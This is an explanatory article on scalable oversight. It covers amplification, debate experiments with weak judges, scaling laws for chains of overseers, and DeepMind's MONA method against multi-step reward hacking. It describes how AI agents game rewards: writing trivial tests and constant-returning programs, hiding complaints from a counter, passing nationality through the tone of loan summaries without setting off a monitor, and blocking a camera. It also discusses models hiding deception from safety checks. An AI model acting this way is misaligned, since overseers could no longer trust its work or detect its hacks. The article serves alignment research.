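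### Training on an assisted overseer's ratings

Christiano's main proposal for keeping the overseer ahead is bootstrapping. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano argues that this can continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limits the agent.

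The overseer, Hugh, can judge an agent that knows more, Arthur, mostly by consulting Arthur while rating its proposals. Suppose Arthur proposes refusing to pay the supplier's invoice. Before rating this, Hugh asks another copy of Arthur what the contract says about late deliveries. That copy's answer is also an action that Hugh might rate, with help from a further copy, and so on. Although this definition is an infinite regress, training only requires Hugh to give real ratings on a sample of the proposals, which a model learns to predict. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but as it learns, Hugh and Arthur together become a better overseer and produce better training data.

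Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version of this called approval-based amplification. Here $\text{Amp}(M)$ stands for a human who answers a question with access to the model $M$. The training loop runs as follows:

1. The current model produces an output.
2. A human rates the output with help from copies of the current model.
3. Training adjusts the model to produce outputs that this assisted human rates more highly.
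4. The human consults the new model from then on, and the loop repeats.

The model can do some of the ratings in the human's place, either a fixed share of the time or whenever it is confident.

Imitative amplification uses the same assisted human but trains the model to copy the human's answers. If $M_k$ is the current model and $q$ a question, the two targets for the next model are:

$$\text{imitation: } \min_M \; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,\text{distance}\big(M(q),\, \text{Amp}(M_k)(q)\big)\big] \qquad \text{approval: } \max_M \; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,\text{rating of } M(q) \text{ by } \text{Amp}(M_k)\,\big]$$

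An imitator learns to send the supplier the letter that Hugh and his assistants would have written, whereas a model trained on approval can send one that they would rate above their own. The model might have found a better argument or one that only sounds better.

Hubinger's assessment depends on this difference. With perfect training, imitation leads to a system called HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who answer questions by consulting one another. The people in HCH could make mistakes, and some hard tasks may not break down into parts that people can do. But people do all of the thinking in it, and the designers can choose and instruct them.

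In the approval-based version, the tree alternates between people and models that try to win the approval of the people and models below them. To show that this tree is safe, one would have to analyse the models at every level, any of which might be gaming its ratings. Hubinger thinks safety would be quite difficult to guarantee. The designers could recover HCH by having the human rate each answer by how close it is to what the human would have done before seeing it, but the model would then have no reason to improve on the human's answer.

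Hubinger pairs approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training. The assisted human also estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, and training raises approval and lowers that estimate. In practice, a single rating can include both. This is meant to push the model away from deception throughout training, because occasional inspections might come after the model has already become deceptive and started hiding it. But the model might learn to get a low estimate without being safe, for example by making its internal workings harder to read.

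Approval makes this risk worse in one respect, because the model already has an incentive to fool the human who rates it and might also hide facts during the safety check. But it has also been trained to give the human useful information, which could make the check more effective. Hubinger leaves open which effect would be larger.

The effect on performance is also uncertain. If people recognise good ideas much more easily than they produce them, approval should lead to better results than imitation. If a model learns to produce compelling but useless ideas, the results could be worse than imitation's, though they might look better for a while. People would quickly notice a bad idea if it failed its first test, but not if it took years to fail.

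### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers have tested parts of this by having weak language models, or people, judge the work of stronger models. In consultancy, the simplest arrangement, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In earlier experiments, researchers often told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors human judges made arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Judges did better in debates, where a second model argued for the opposing answer.

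These consultants were following instructions to mislead, so the results don't show what happens when a model argues for its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested that case by having a strong model solve a problem and defend its solution. In the debate condition, the strong model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a computer could check.

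The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what they had been told.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked: without / with critic |
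|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

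The critic helped in three of the five pairings. One of these gains, the first figure in the table, depended partly on the prompt's wording and fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is useful for training because a model learns to produce more bad answers when they get high ratings.

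Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but it judged solutions much better with the critic's help. This supports the hope that an overseer can rate work it couldn't do. The strong models were also better at checking solutions than at finding them, solving 60–74% of the problems but scoring 76–91% as checkers.

But debate can fail even when the critic is good at checking. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without testing it. In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The critic had raised the limit on the overseer's judgment to roughly its own level. Bootstrapping needs this, but it also means the overseer inherits most of the critic's blind spots.

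Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap either. Hugh might therefore need only one independent criticism of each proposal. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also didn't train any model on the judges' ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judges would stay accurate when rating a model that had learned what they approve of.

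Debate may not be the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared it with a procedure in which two strong models work together to resolve their disagreement. This procedure beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. The judges included the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

None of these experiments tested a chain of overseers, in which each model helps to supervise the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how reliable such a chain would be. They had language models play four games in which one side, Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. They rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win ten games out of eleven. They then related these ratings to a measure of general ability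 and calculated how often a chain would succeed if its final system was 400 points more capable than the first Guard:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

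The success rates were even lower for stronger final systems. Debate did best, partly because accuracy rose with the judge's skill and did not fall as the debaters improved.

Smaller steps don't always help in this calculation, because every step has to succeed and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In one example, the final system starts with a 300-point advantage over the first Guard, and the formula gives direct oversight a 15% chance of success. Adding one intermediate model raises this to 18%, but with two it falls to 16% and with three to 14%. Each added model makes the individual steps easier, but after the first, not by enough to make up for the extra chance of failure.

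These figures don't directly predict how well Christiano's scheme would work, because Engels and colleagues instructed the Houdinis to defeat oversight, whereas bootstrapping tries to produce a successor that does not aim to. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a chain of small steps is safe because each step is small. The argument for bootstrapping depends on the assisted overseer making success very likely at every step.

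Evidence from everyday use is scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

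## Training with a short horizon and far-sighted approval

Researchers use amplification to extend what an overseer can judge. Google DeepMind's MONA is meant for agents that might find strategies that even an assisted overseer couldn't understand. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues compare the behaviour that people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Methods such as debate widen the beam, while MONA leaves it the same size and removes the reward for acting outside it.

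Long-horizon RL passes credit from later rewards back to earlier actions, which can teach an agent a plan that works for reasons nobody understands. The overseer can also supply foresight, by giving an action a high score now because it looks useful for later. MONA relies on the overseer's foresight and doesn't pass credit back, so a preparatory step is rewarded only if the overseer can see the point of it.

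### The objective

Under ordinary RL, the best action at step $i$, in situation $s_i$, is

$$a_i = \operatorname{argmax}_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a single step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum over later steps and adds an approval term:

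$$a_i = \operatorname{argmax}_a \big(\, r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \,\big)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ comes from the task, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without checking what the action led to, because otherwise the approval would still train the agent on later rewards.

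"Myopic" describes the agent's training, but the agent may still carry out long plans. It can finish a long job after learning one approved step at a time, just as a language model that learned by predicting one word at a time can write a coherent page.

Suppose the email assistant, which can hide complaints in a folder its counter skips, has ten open complaints and two steps. At the first step, it can either sort the complaints by urgency or create the folder. At the second, its reward is the number of complaints that disappear from the counter. It has time to answer four complaints properly if it sorted them first, but it can move all ten into the folder if it created one. Hugh, who doesn't know that the counter skips the folder, rates the first step by how useful it looks. He gives sorting 3 and the folder 1, because another folder seems harmless but not much help.

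| First action | Hugh's rating at step 1 | Best reward at step 2 | Total that ordinary RL compares | Score that MONA compares at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by urgency | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Create the folder | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 1$, the agent trained with ordinary RL learns to create the folder, because doing so earns a total of 11 rather than 7. The MONA agent sorts the complaints, because that step scores 3 and creating the folder scores 1, and then answers four of them. Both agents train on the same scores, and Hugh never notices the trick.

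To stop the ordinary agent through his ratings, Hugh would have to rate the folder below −3, and he has no reason to do that unless he suspects how much the folder could earn later. Under MONA, any rating below 3 is enough. Discounting later rewards would also work, but only if the discount were severe. The ordinary agent prefers sorting when $3 + 4\gamma > 1 + 10\gamma$, which means $\gamma$ must be below one third. MONA treats later rewards as if $\gamma$ were 0.

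MONA would fail if Hugh liked tidy folders and rated the new one 4. The agent would create the folder, and at the second step moving the complaints would get the highest reward. MONA would also fail if the folder had existed from the start, because the agent could then carry out the whole hack in one action.

A MONA agent's performance over a whole task depends on the approval. Suppose the approval equals the total reward an expert could expect from the next situation onwards. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. By a standard result in RL, an agent that does this at every step gets at least as much reward as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. Farquhar and colleagues use this argument to show that MONA can improve on imitation. But the guarantee covers only measured reward. Approval based on the expected reward of an expert who hides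 complaints would teach the agent to hide them too.

### Horizons between one step and the whole task

Designers can also choose a horizon of $M$ steps. Counting the present step as the first, training then looks for the behaviour that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j,a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1},a_{i+M-1})\Big]$$

With $M = 1$, this is MONA, and when $M$ covers the whole task, it is essentially ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues number the steps slightly differently in their formula. Rewards within the horizon can count in full and those beyond it don't count at all, whereas a discount reduces later rewards gradually. For the email assistant, $M = 2$ already covers the whole task, and the folder again scores higher, 10 to 4.

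When the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still affect the present action indirectly, despite the cut-off in the formula. With $M = 2$, for example, training at step 1 counts the reward at step 2, but training has also shaped the agent's behaviour at step 2 to take account of step 3. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than optimising for those rewards directly, though they find its effects hard to predict.

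A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon earns a total reward of 91 and one with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a far worse result at the third. An agent can also accidentally find a hack that takes more steps than its horizon covers, if the preparatory steps happen to bring reward early. For this reason, the researchers can't prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks, although they consider finding one by accident much less dangerous than searching for one.

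### What the agent has reason to control

They do prove a result about incentives, Theorem 3.1. They draw each training method as a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to whatever it influences, and apply a criterion from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. By this criterion, an agent has a control incentive over something if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to a reward included in its objective.

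Under ordinary RL, an action affects the present situation, which affects the next one, and so on to the end of the task. Each situation affects a reward included in the objective, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them and all the later rewards. Under MONA, the objective includes only the present reward and the present approval, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the situation they depend on, but nothing later.

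The email assistant therefore gains nothing at step 1 by arranging what the counter will show at step 2. It would still gain from a higher rating at step 1, which it might get by describing the folder as a filing system that will save Hugh time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not remove this incentive to manipulate the source of the approval.

The theorem is about what training rewards, but a trained model can also have tendencies that its RL training didn't reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might still pursue multi-step hacks.

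### Weak tests and worse programs

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three simplified environments, two of which used language models. In the main comparisons, both methods received identical feedback at every step and differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier actions. The agents trained with ordinary RL learned to hack the reward even though they also received ratings for individual steps, an approach known as process supervision.

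In the first environment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. It read a Python problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program to solve it. Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's main score was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This score counted ten times as much as the rating of the tests. Farquhar and colleagues measured true performance with separate, higher-quality tests that they kept out of training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

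Gemini was already good at problems like these, so RL had little room to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues lowered its starting performance by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training, so the environment differs somewhat from normal practice.

Both agents' programs improved for the first 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests had already begun to differ. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking heavily. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it repeated one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA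 agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent routinely repeated one test and wrote programs that returned a constant.

The ordinary agent ended with a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did badly on the separate tests, where the MONA agent did much better. Both agents had tried weak tests during training, so the difference wasn't because the MONA agent never came across the hack.

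Ten copies of a trivial test are still valid and correct, so the first step's rating gave the agent almost no reason to avoid them, and it did not reward good coverage. MONA's success here therefore seems to depend a good deal on Gemini's existing tendency to write fairly reasonable tests. Without credit from the second step, nothing in training pushed the model towards worse ones. In a task where the model's first attempts were poor, the overseer would have to reward good preparation explicitly.

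### Which loan decisions depended on nationality

The second environment tested whether an agent would use information that its designers had told it to leave out. Gemini read an invented loan application and wrote a summary that was supposed to omit the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A separate copy of Gemini acted as a monitor and lowered the agent's reward if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

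Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an agent could get more reward by cheating. They first labelled an application "accept" if the applicant earned more than they spent and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. An agent that used only the finances could be right 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, its average reward would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Any agent that reliably scored more must have been using nationality.

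The agent trained with ordinary RL scored above this limit in five runs, while the MONA agent scored close to it. Neither set off the monitor, whose average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1, so anyone relying on the monitor alone would conclude that both agents were following the rule.

To find out what was driving the decisions, Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision they counted as correct. The swap would not affect an agent that ignored nationality, but an agent that relied on it completely would go from always right to always wrong. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change. The ordinary agent had been passing on nationality indirectly, through the way it presented the other facts.

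In the revised version of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues checked whether this was really a multi-step hack, since a slanted summary might sway any reader. They gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the ordinary agent had only a small advantage over the untrained copy, so the summaries were mostly exploiting a reaction that Gemini already had. The advantage then grew as the agent learned to read its own summaries better than the untrained copy could. By the end, its success depended on the two steps working together, so the agent seems to have started with something close to a single-step hack and then learned a multi-step one.

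The revised paper reports a mistake that changes what the experiment shows about monitoring. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, and the agent trained with ordinary RL still passed nationality on indirectly without mentioning it openly.

In the reversed run, the agent hid the information even though the monitor did not punish it for being open. Such punishment had been the obvious explanation for the first result. Farquhar and colleagues think the agent probably hid the information because Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before RL, and this shaped what it tried during training. The comparison between MONA and ordinary RL still holds, because it was the reward for the loan decision that made nationality useful. But the experiment is weaker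 evidence that training against a monitor teaches a model to evade it. It is also little help in judging how much good approval contributes, because reversing the sign of the first-step score had so little effect.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It has no language model, so Farquhar and colleagues could study longer sequences of actions. Most experiments used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and allowed up to 50 steps. The agent earned 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The episode ended when a camera detected a box entering the hole, so an honest agent could deliver only one box, but an agent could deliver both if it first pushed one into the camera's line of sight.

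The reward for the second box equals the total penalty for 100 steps, and every episode has fewer steps than that. An agent that can plan far enough ahead will therefore always find the hack worthwhile.

Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on a reward of 1 for the first box and −1 for every further one. They worked out the best behaviour under this reward and used the value of each situation under that behaviour as the overseer's foresight. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box and stopped. As they lengthened the horizon, the agent began to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was some horizon at which it performed strongly without hacking.

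Another experiment removed the approval altogether. The agent could then complete the task only with a longer horizon. With a short horizon, it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so a bad enough approval signal can be worse than none. These results fit the objective's design, in which the short horizon removes the reason to hack and the approval makes the agent competent.

These results came from value iteration, a method that calculates the best action for every situation in a small environment. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, for about a million steps in each of ten trials. From the data they released, Heath reports how often the trained agents showed each kind of behaviour:

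| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and delivered extra boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Delivered one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Heath took these figures from the released results without repeating the full training, so they confirm the original runs' results but are not an independent replication. The approval in these runs was also as good as possible because it came from a known solution to the task. No human overseer could provide approval that good for a task whose solution nobody knows.

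### Unlearning a hack, and a hack that never came

An agent may avoid a hack because training gave it no reason to hack or because it never tried the hack. To tell which, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. In all three trials the agent stopped blocking it and learned the intended behaviour, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. Since the agent had already fully learned the hack, the lack of an incentive must explain why it stopped. The experiment used a grid with exact approval, and no one has tested whether a language model would give up an established hack as readily.

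Another language-model environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had a private valuation of each item. The winner earned the difference between its valuation and the price it paid. Each agent was guaranteed to have the higher valuation in half of the auctions.

If the limits are 10 and 8, ordinary bidding pushes the price to about 8 and the winner earns about 2. If the agent with the lower limit stays out, the winner can pay a penny and earn 9.99, and the agents can take turns doing this. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to find such an arrangement because it learned from the whole series of auctions. They expected MONA's agents to keep competing because MONA learned from one auction at a time.

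The MONA agents bid competitively, but the agents trained with ordinary RL eventually did too. The ordinary RL agents tried several ways of coordinating, including openly telling each other their limits, and earned higher rewards when they did, but they still went back to competitive bidding. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the learning set-up, which had two agents changing at once and much longer episodes. Ordinary RL therefore produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

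The auctions show that training doesn't always produce a multi-step hack, even when one would be profitable. Farquhar and colleagues chose the environments in their main results to make hacks easy to produce and observe. One of the team said, in reply to a comment on their blog post, that they had first tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work on language models. The experiments show that MONA can prevent hacks that ordinary RL learns, but they don't measure how often ordinary RL would learn them in commercial training.

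### Compared with RLHF and the 2014 design

RLHF for a chatbot is often short-sighted in MONA's sense, because training optimizes each response for its own rating alone. MONA applies the same restriction to tasks with many steps. The overseer also judges how useful each step will be later, and the task can supply its own immediate reward, such as one for a program that runs.

Process supervision and MONA both use feedback on individual steps, so they are easy to confuse. The experiments show why that feedback isn't enough if training still adds up the scores over the whole task.

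| Method | When the rating is used | Does the score for a later step affect the present action? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2014 design | Just before each action | No |
| RLHF on single responses | During training | No |
| Process supervision with ordinary RL | During training | Yes |
| MONA | During training | No |

Christiano's agent, Arthur, predicts Hugh's ratings every time it acts. A MONA agent learns from ratings during training, then acts on what it has learned without needing to predict a rating.

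This makes the agent's behaviour harder to change. If Hugh decides in June that he wants to see every refund before it goes out, updating Arthur's approval predictor changes Arthur's next decision about a refund. A MONA agent may carry on as before until someone retrains it or gives it a new instruction of a kind it has learned to follow. Its training also has to generalise to situations that nobody rated. Arthur's predictor has to generalise too, but Arthur at least consults it for each decision.

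Because the ratings are used in training, the overseer can be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from a large forecasting exercise, or even from thousands of hours of research into what an action might lead to. A MONA agent needs the result of that work only for the actions in its training data, whereas Arthur would have to predict it before every action.

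Training the agent would have little point if the overseer could choose every action just as well. A reader commenting on the blog post suggested comparing MONA with an overseer that does choose every action. The team replied that true performance rose during training in both language-model environments, even though the agent and its AI rater were the same underlying model. Some of this improvement came from other feedback, such as whether a program passed its tests. The coding agent, unlike its rater, was also prompted to do badly. The results are an encouraging sign that an agent could overtake its overseer, but they don't isolate how much the approval contributed.

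### How large a step should be

MONA cannot prevent a hack that fits into one step, so its protection depends heavily on what designers count as a step. In the coding environment, the whole program was one step. Farquhar and colleagues found that the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, completing the hack in a single action. The penalty for long programs, not MONA's short horizon, removed the incentive to do this.

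Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any step that could do unacceptable harm by itself. Many tasks have a natural unit, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a web server. A weak agent can probably take long steps safely, but the safe size for a strongly superhuman agent is unknown and might be very small.

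Shifting the problem to single steps should help because they are easier to judge. One action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation than a long sequence does, and it is less likely to lead to situations that no person has seen before. Designers can also limit how much any one step can change. These expectations are reasonable, but weaker when a single step is a long program or a persuasive report.

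Farquhar and colleagues varied the length of the hack in a version of Camera Dropbox with four partly transparent boxes, where blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Larger steps would have been safe for the same reason. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to use a low estimate.

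A reader of the blog post asked how this would work for an agent that operates a computer, and whether the agent would learn to take actions that looked good but achieved nothing. A member of the team replied that individual clicks would be too small a unit, and suggested steps of perhaps a hundred clicks. A task with 10,000 clicks would then need 100 ratings. The team member also recommended showing the overseer the screen that immediately follows each action, to avoid simple mistakes. This relaxes the rule against looking at results by only one step.

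The same reply described how a fairly weak agent might fail. While booking a restaurant table, it might open the menu because an inattentive overseer approved of the click. The overseer would then see the menu and approve of going back, then of clicking the link for bookings. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but would still book the table. This kind of recovery is plausible when the agent can undo its mistakes, but the example is much less reassuring about mistakes involving a payment or a deleted file.

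### When developers should use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They expected it to lower measured performance, and thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first. They proposed MONA for later systems whose hacks people might be unable to detect or correct, and they wanted researchers to understand the method before anyone needed it.

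The MONA paper makes an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. It compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. An agent trained with ordinary RL may learn behaviour that the monitor misses, because that behaviour keeps the later reward. Under MONA, the agent has no later reward to protect, so evading the monitor helps only if it raises the present score. The antibiotic comparison is a sensible warning, but because of the reversed sign in the loan experiment, the paper's results support it less directly than they first seemed to.

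Google DeepMind has continued to describe MONA as research. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (April 2025) presented it as part of an effort to keep AI systems' long-term planning understandable to people. Farquhar and colleagues published the MONA paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. By then, the core team had moved on to other projects, according to a comment on their blog post.

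A year later, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, listed MONA as an alternative strategy that their group explores alongside ways of strengthening the overseer. They reported that other safety work had reached production, including monitors for agents that Google uses internally and probes that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. They did not report any production use of MONA. Their summary covers only Google DeepMind, so it does not show whether another developer has trained a model this way.

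## How far approval may depend on results

A MONA agent learns to take the steps its overseer approves of, so its safety depends on what the overseer looks at before giving a score. In the email example, Hugh gives the new folder a low rating because he sees little use for it. Suppose he instead waits until evening, finds that the counter shows no open complaints, and then rates the folder highly. The agent will learn to hide complaints. Training still doesn't pass credit back from the second step to the first, but Hugh's rating of the first step now includes credit for the second step's result.

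Farquhar and colleagues prevent this with a rule against checking what an action led to. The rule also excludes several existing ways of rating steps automatically, such as scoring a line of a mathematical solution by how often continuations from it reach the right answer. Designers can still use a hand-written function, a model of people's preferences, or AI raters that look for signs of good practice. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it. This still keeps later rewards out of training, but it gives the agent another chance to mislead the overseer within a single step.

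### Six ways to rate the same folder

Many options lie between a pure forecast and a full look at the result. Farquhar and colleagues list six, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect that, if training optimises well, approval that depends more on outcomes will bring higher measured reward and less safety.

The email assistant is again choosing between sorting its ten complaints and creating the folder. Suppose the approval for each step is the number of complaints expected to leave the counter by evening. The agent can answer four complaints if it sorts them first and two if it doesn't. Hugh is slower and can answer three with sorting and one without.

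| | Where the approval comes from | Sorting | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugh's forecast of how he would finish the job | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Hugh's forecast of how the agent would finish it | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | A forecast by someone better at predicting than Hugh | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | Hugh finishes the job in a copy of the inbox | 3 | 1, or 10 if the agent steers him |
| 5 | The agent finishes the job in a copy of the inbox | 4 | 10, or 2 if the trick fails in the copy |
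| 6 | The agent finishes the job in the real inbox | 4 | 10 |

When Hugh imagines finishing the job himself, he doesn't think of hiding complaints, so he expects the folder only to waste time. Judging steps this way is one of the safest options, but the agent gets no credit for a step that Hugh couldn't follow up. If he doesn't know Portuguese, for example, a Portuguese glossary is worthless to him, even if half the complaints come from Lisbon.

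Hugh can instead estimate how useful a step would be if the agent carried on, without seeing what the agent actually does. He can then approve of the glossary, because it is easier to see the point of a plan than to carry it out. The folder still gets a low score. Farquhar and colleagues expect this method to be the right choice in many cases. They used it in their main experiments, where AI models or calculated values took Hugh's place.

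For the third construction, Hugh might open a prediction market on how far the counter will fall. Some traders know that the counter skips the folder. They can make money by betting on ten and have no reason to tell Hugh why, so he gives the market's forecast as his approval.

In the fourth, Hugh finishes the job himself in a realistic simulation, or in the real inbox, and uses the reward he gets as the approval. This prevents hacks that he would almost never carry out. But the agent could name the folder "In progress: move complaints here after reading". If Hugh follows that instruction, he unknowingly completes the hack and the counter falls to zero.

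Letting the agent finish the job in a perfect simulation creates much the same incentives as ordinary RL. A less faithful simulation can be safer in one respect, because the agent can't exploit a flaw that the simulation lacks. For example, if the simulated counter counts complaints in every folder, the agent gains nothing by hiding them. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but point out that designers could just as well run ordinary RL in the simulation.

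In the sixth construction, the overseer lets the agent finish the real task, observes the reward and does the same calculation as ordinary RL. MONA is then equivalent to ordinary RL and offers no benefit.

The order is only a rough guide. The market comes earlier in the list than Hugh working in a copy of the inbox, but in the email example the market rewards the hack immediately, while Hugh rewards it only if the agent steers him. Which is safer depends on what the traders know and how easily the agent can steer Hugh. Farquhar and colleagues leave testing the whole range in a realistic setting to later work.

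### Forecasts that are too good

Farquhar and colleagues' advice on prediction markets is hard to reconcile with a warning later in their paper. They suggest forecasting exercises, including prediction markets, as a source of approval, and the main thing they tell designers to avoid is using the actual outcome of the agent's actions. They later warn that an overseer who relies on a more powerful predictor has to worry about whether that predictor serves the overseer's interests. Both passages were in the first version of the paper, in January 2025, so the warning is not a later correction.

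In their own example, from the loan task, traders might notice that a summary contains a hidden clue to the applicant's nationality, work out that the agent will use it to earn a high reward, and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing about the clue.

At worst, this problem removes MONA's protection entirely. If the market predicts the agent's later rewards perfectly, the approval equals the sum of later rewards that MONA dropped from the objective. Adding the immediate reward then gives exactly the quantity that ordinary RL maximises, so the agent has the same reason to hack as it would under ordinary RL, even though nobody has observed the action's outcome. MONA's protection therefore requires both a ban on observing outcomes and a forecaster that either doesn't foresee the hack or objects to it.

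Hugh could reduce the problem by asking for an explanation instead of a prediction. A market that predicts the counter gives him a number without reasons. If he asked a research team to report how each step would help, the team might tell him that the counter skips the folder, and he could then reject the plan. Farquhar and colleagues' warning covers research teams as well as markets, since a team may also leave out something Hugh would care about, but he could at least check a written explanation.

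### A frozen model finishes the loan

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the fourth construction in the loan task. A frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the application. They used the reward for that decision, instead of the monitor's score, as the approval for the summary.

The agent quickly learned to exploit this arrangement, even though it couldn't agree on a code with its later self. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The nationality swap showed that nationality was again driving the decisions.

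Two summaries by an agent trained with ordinary RL show how tone can convey this information. Both are about a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and neither mentions her nationality. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent presented these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the agent wrote that they left an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration.

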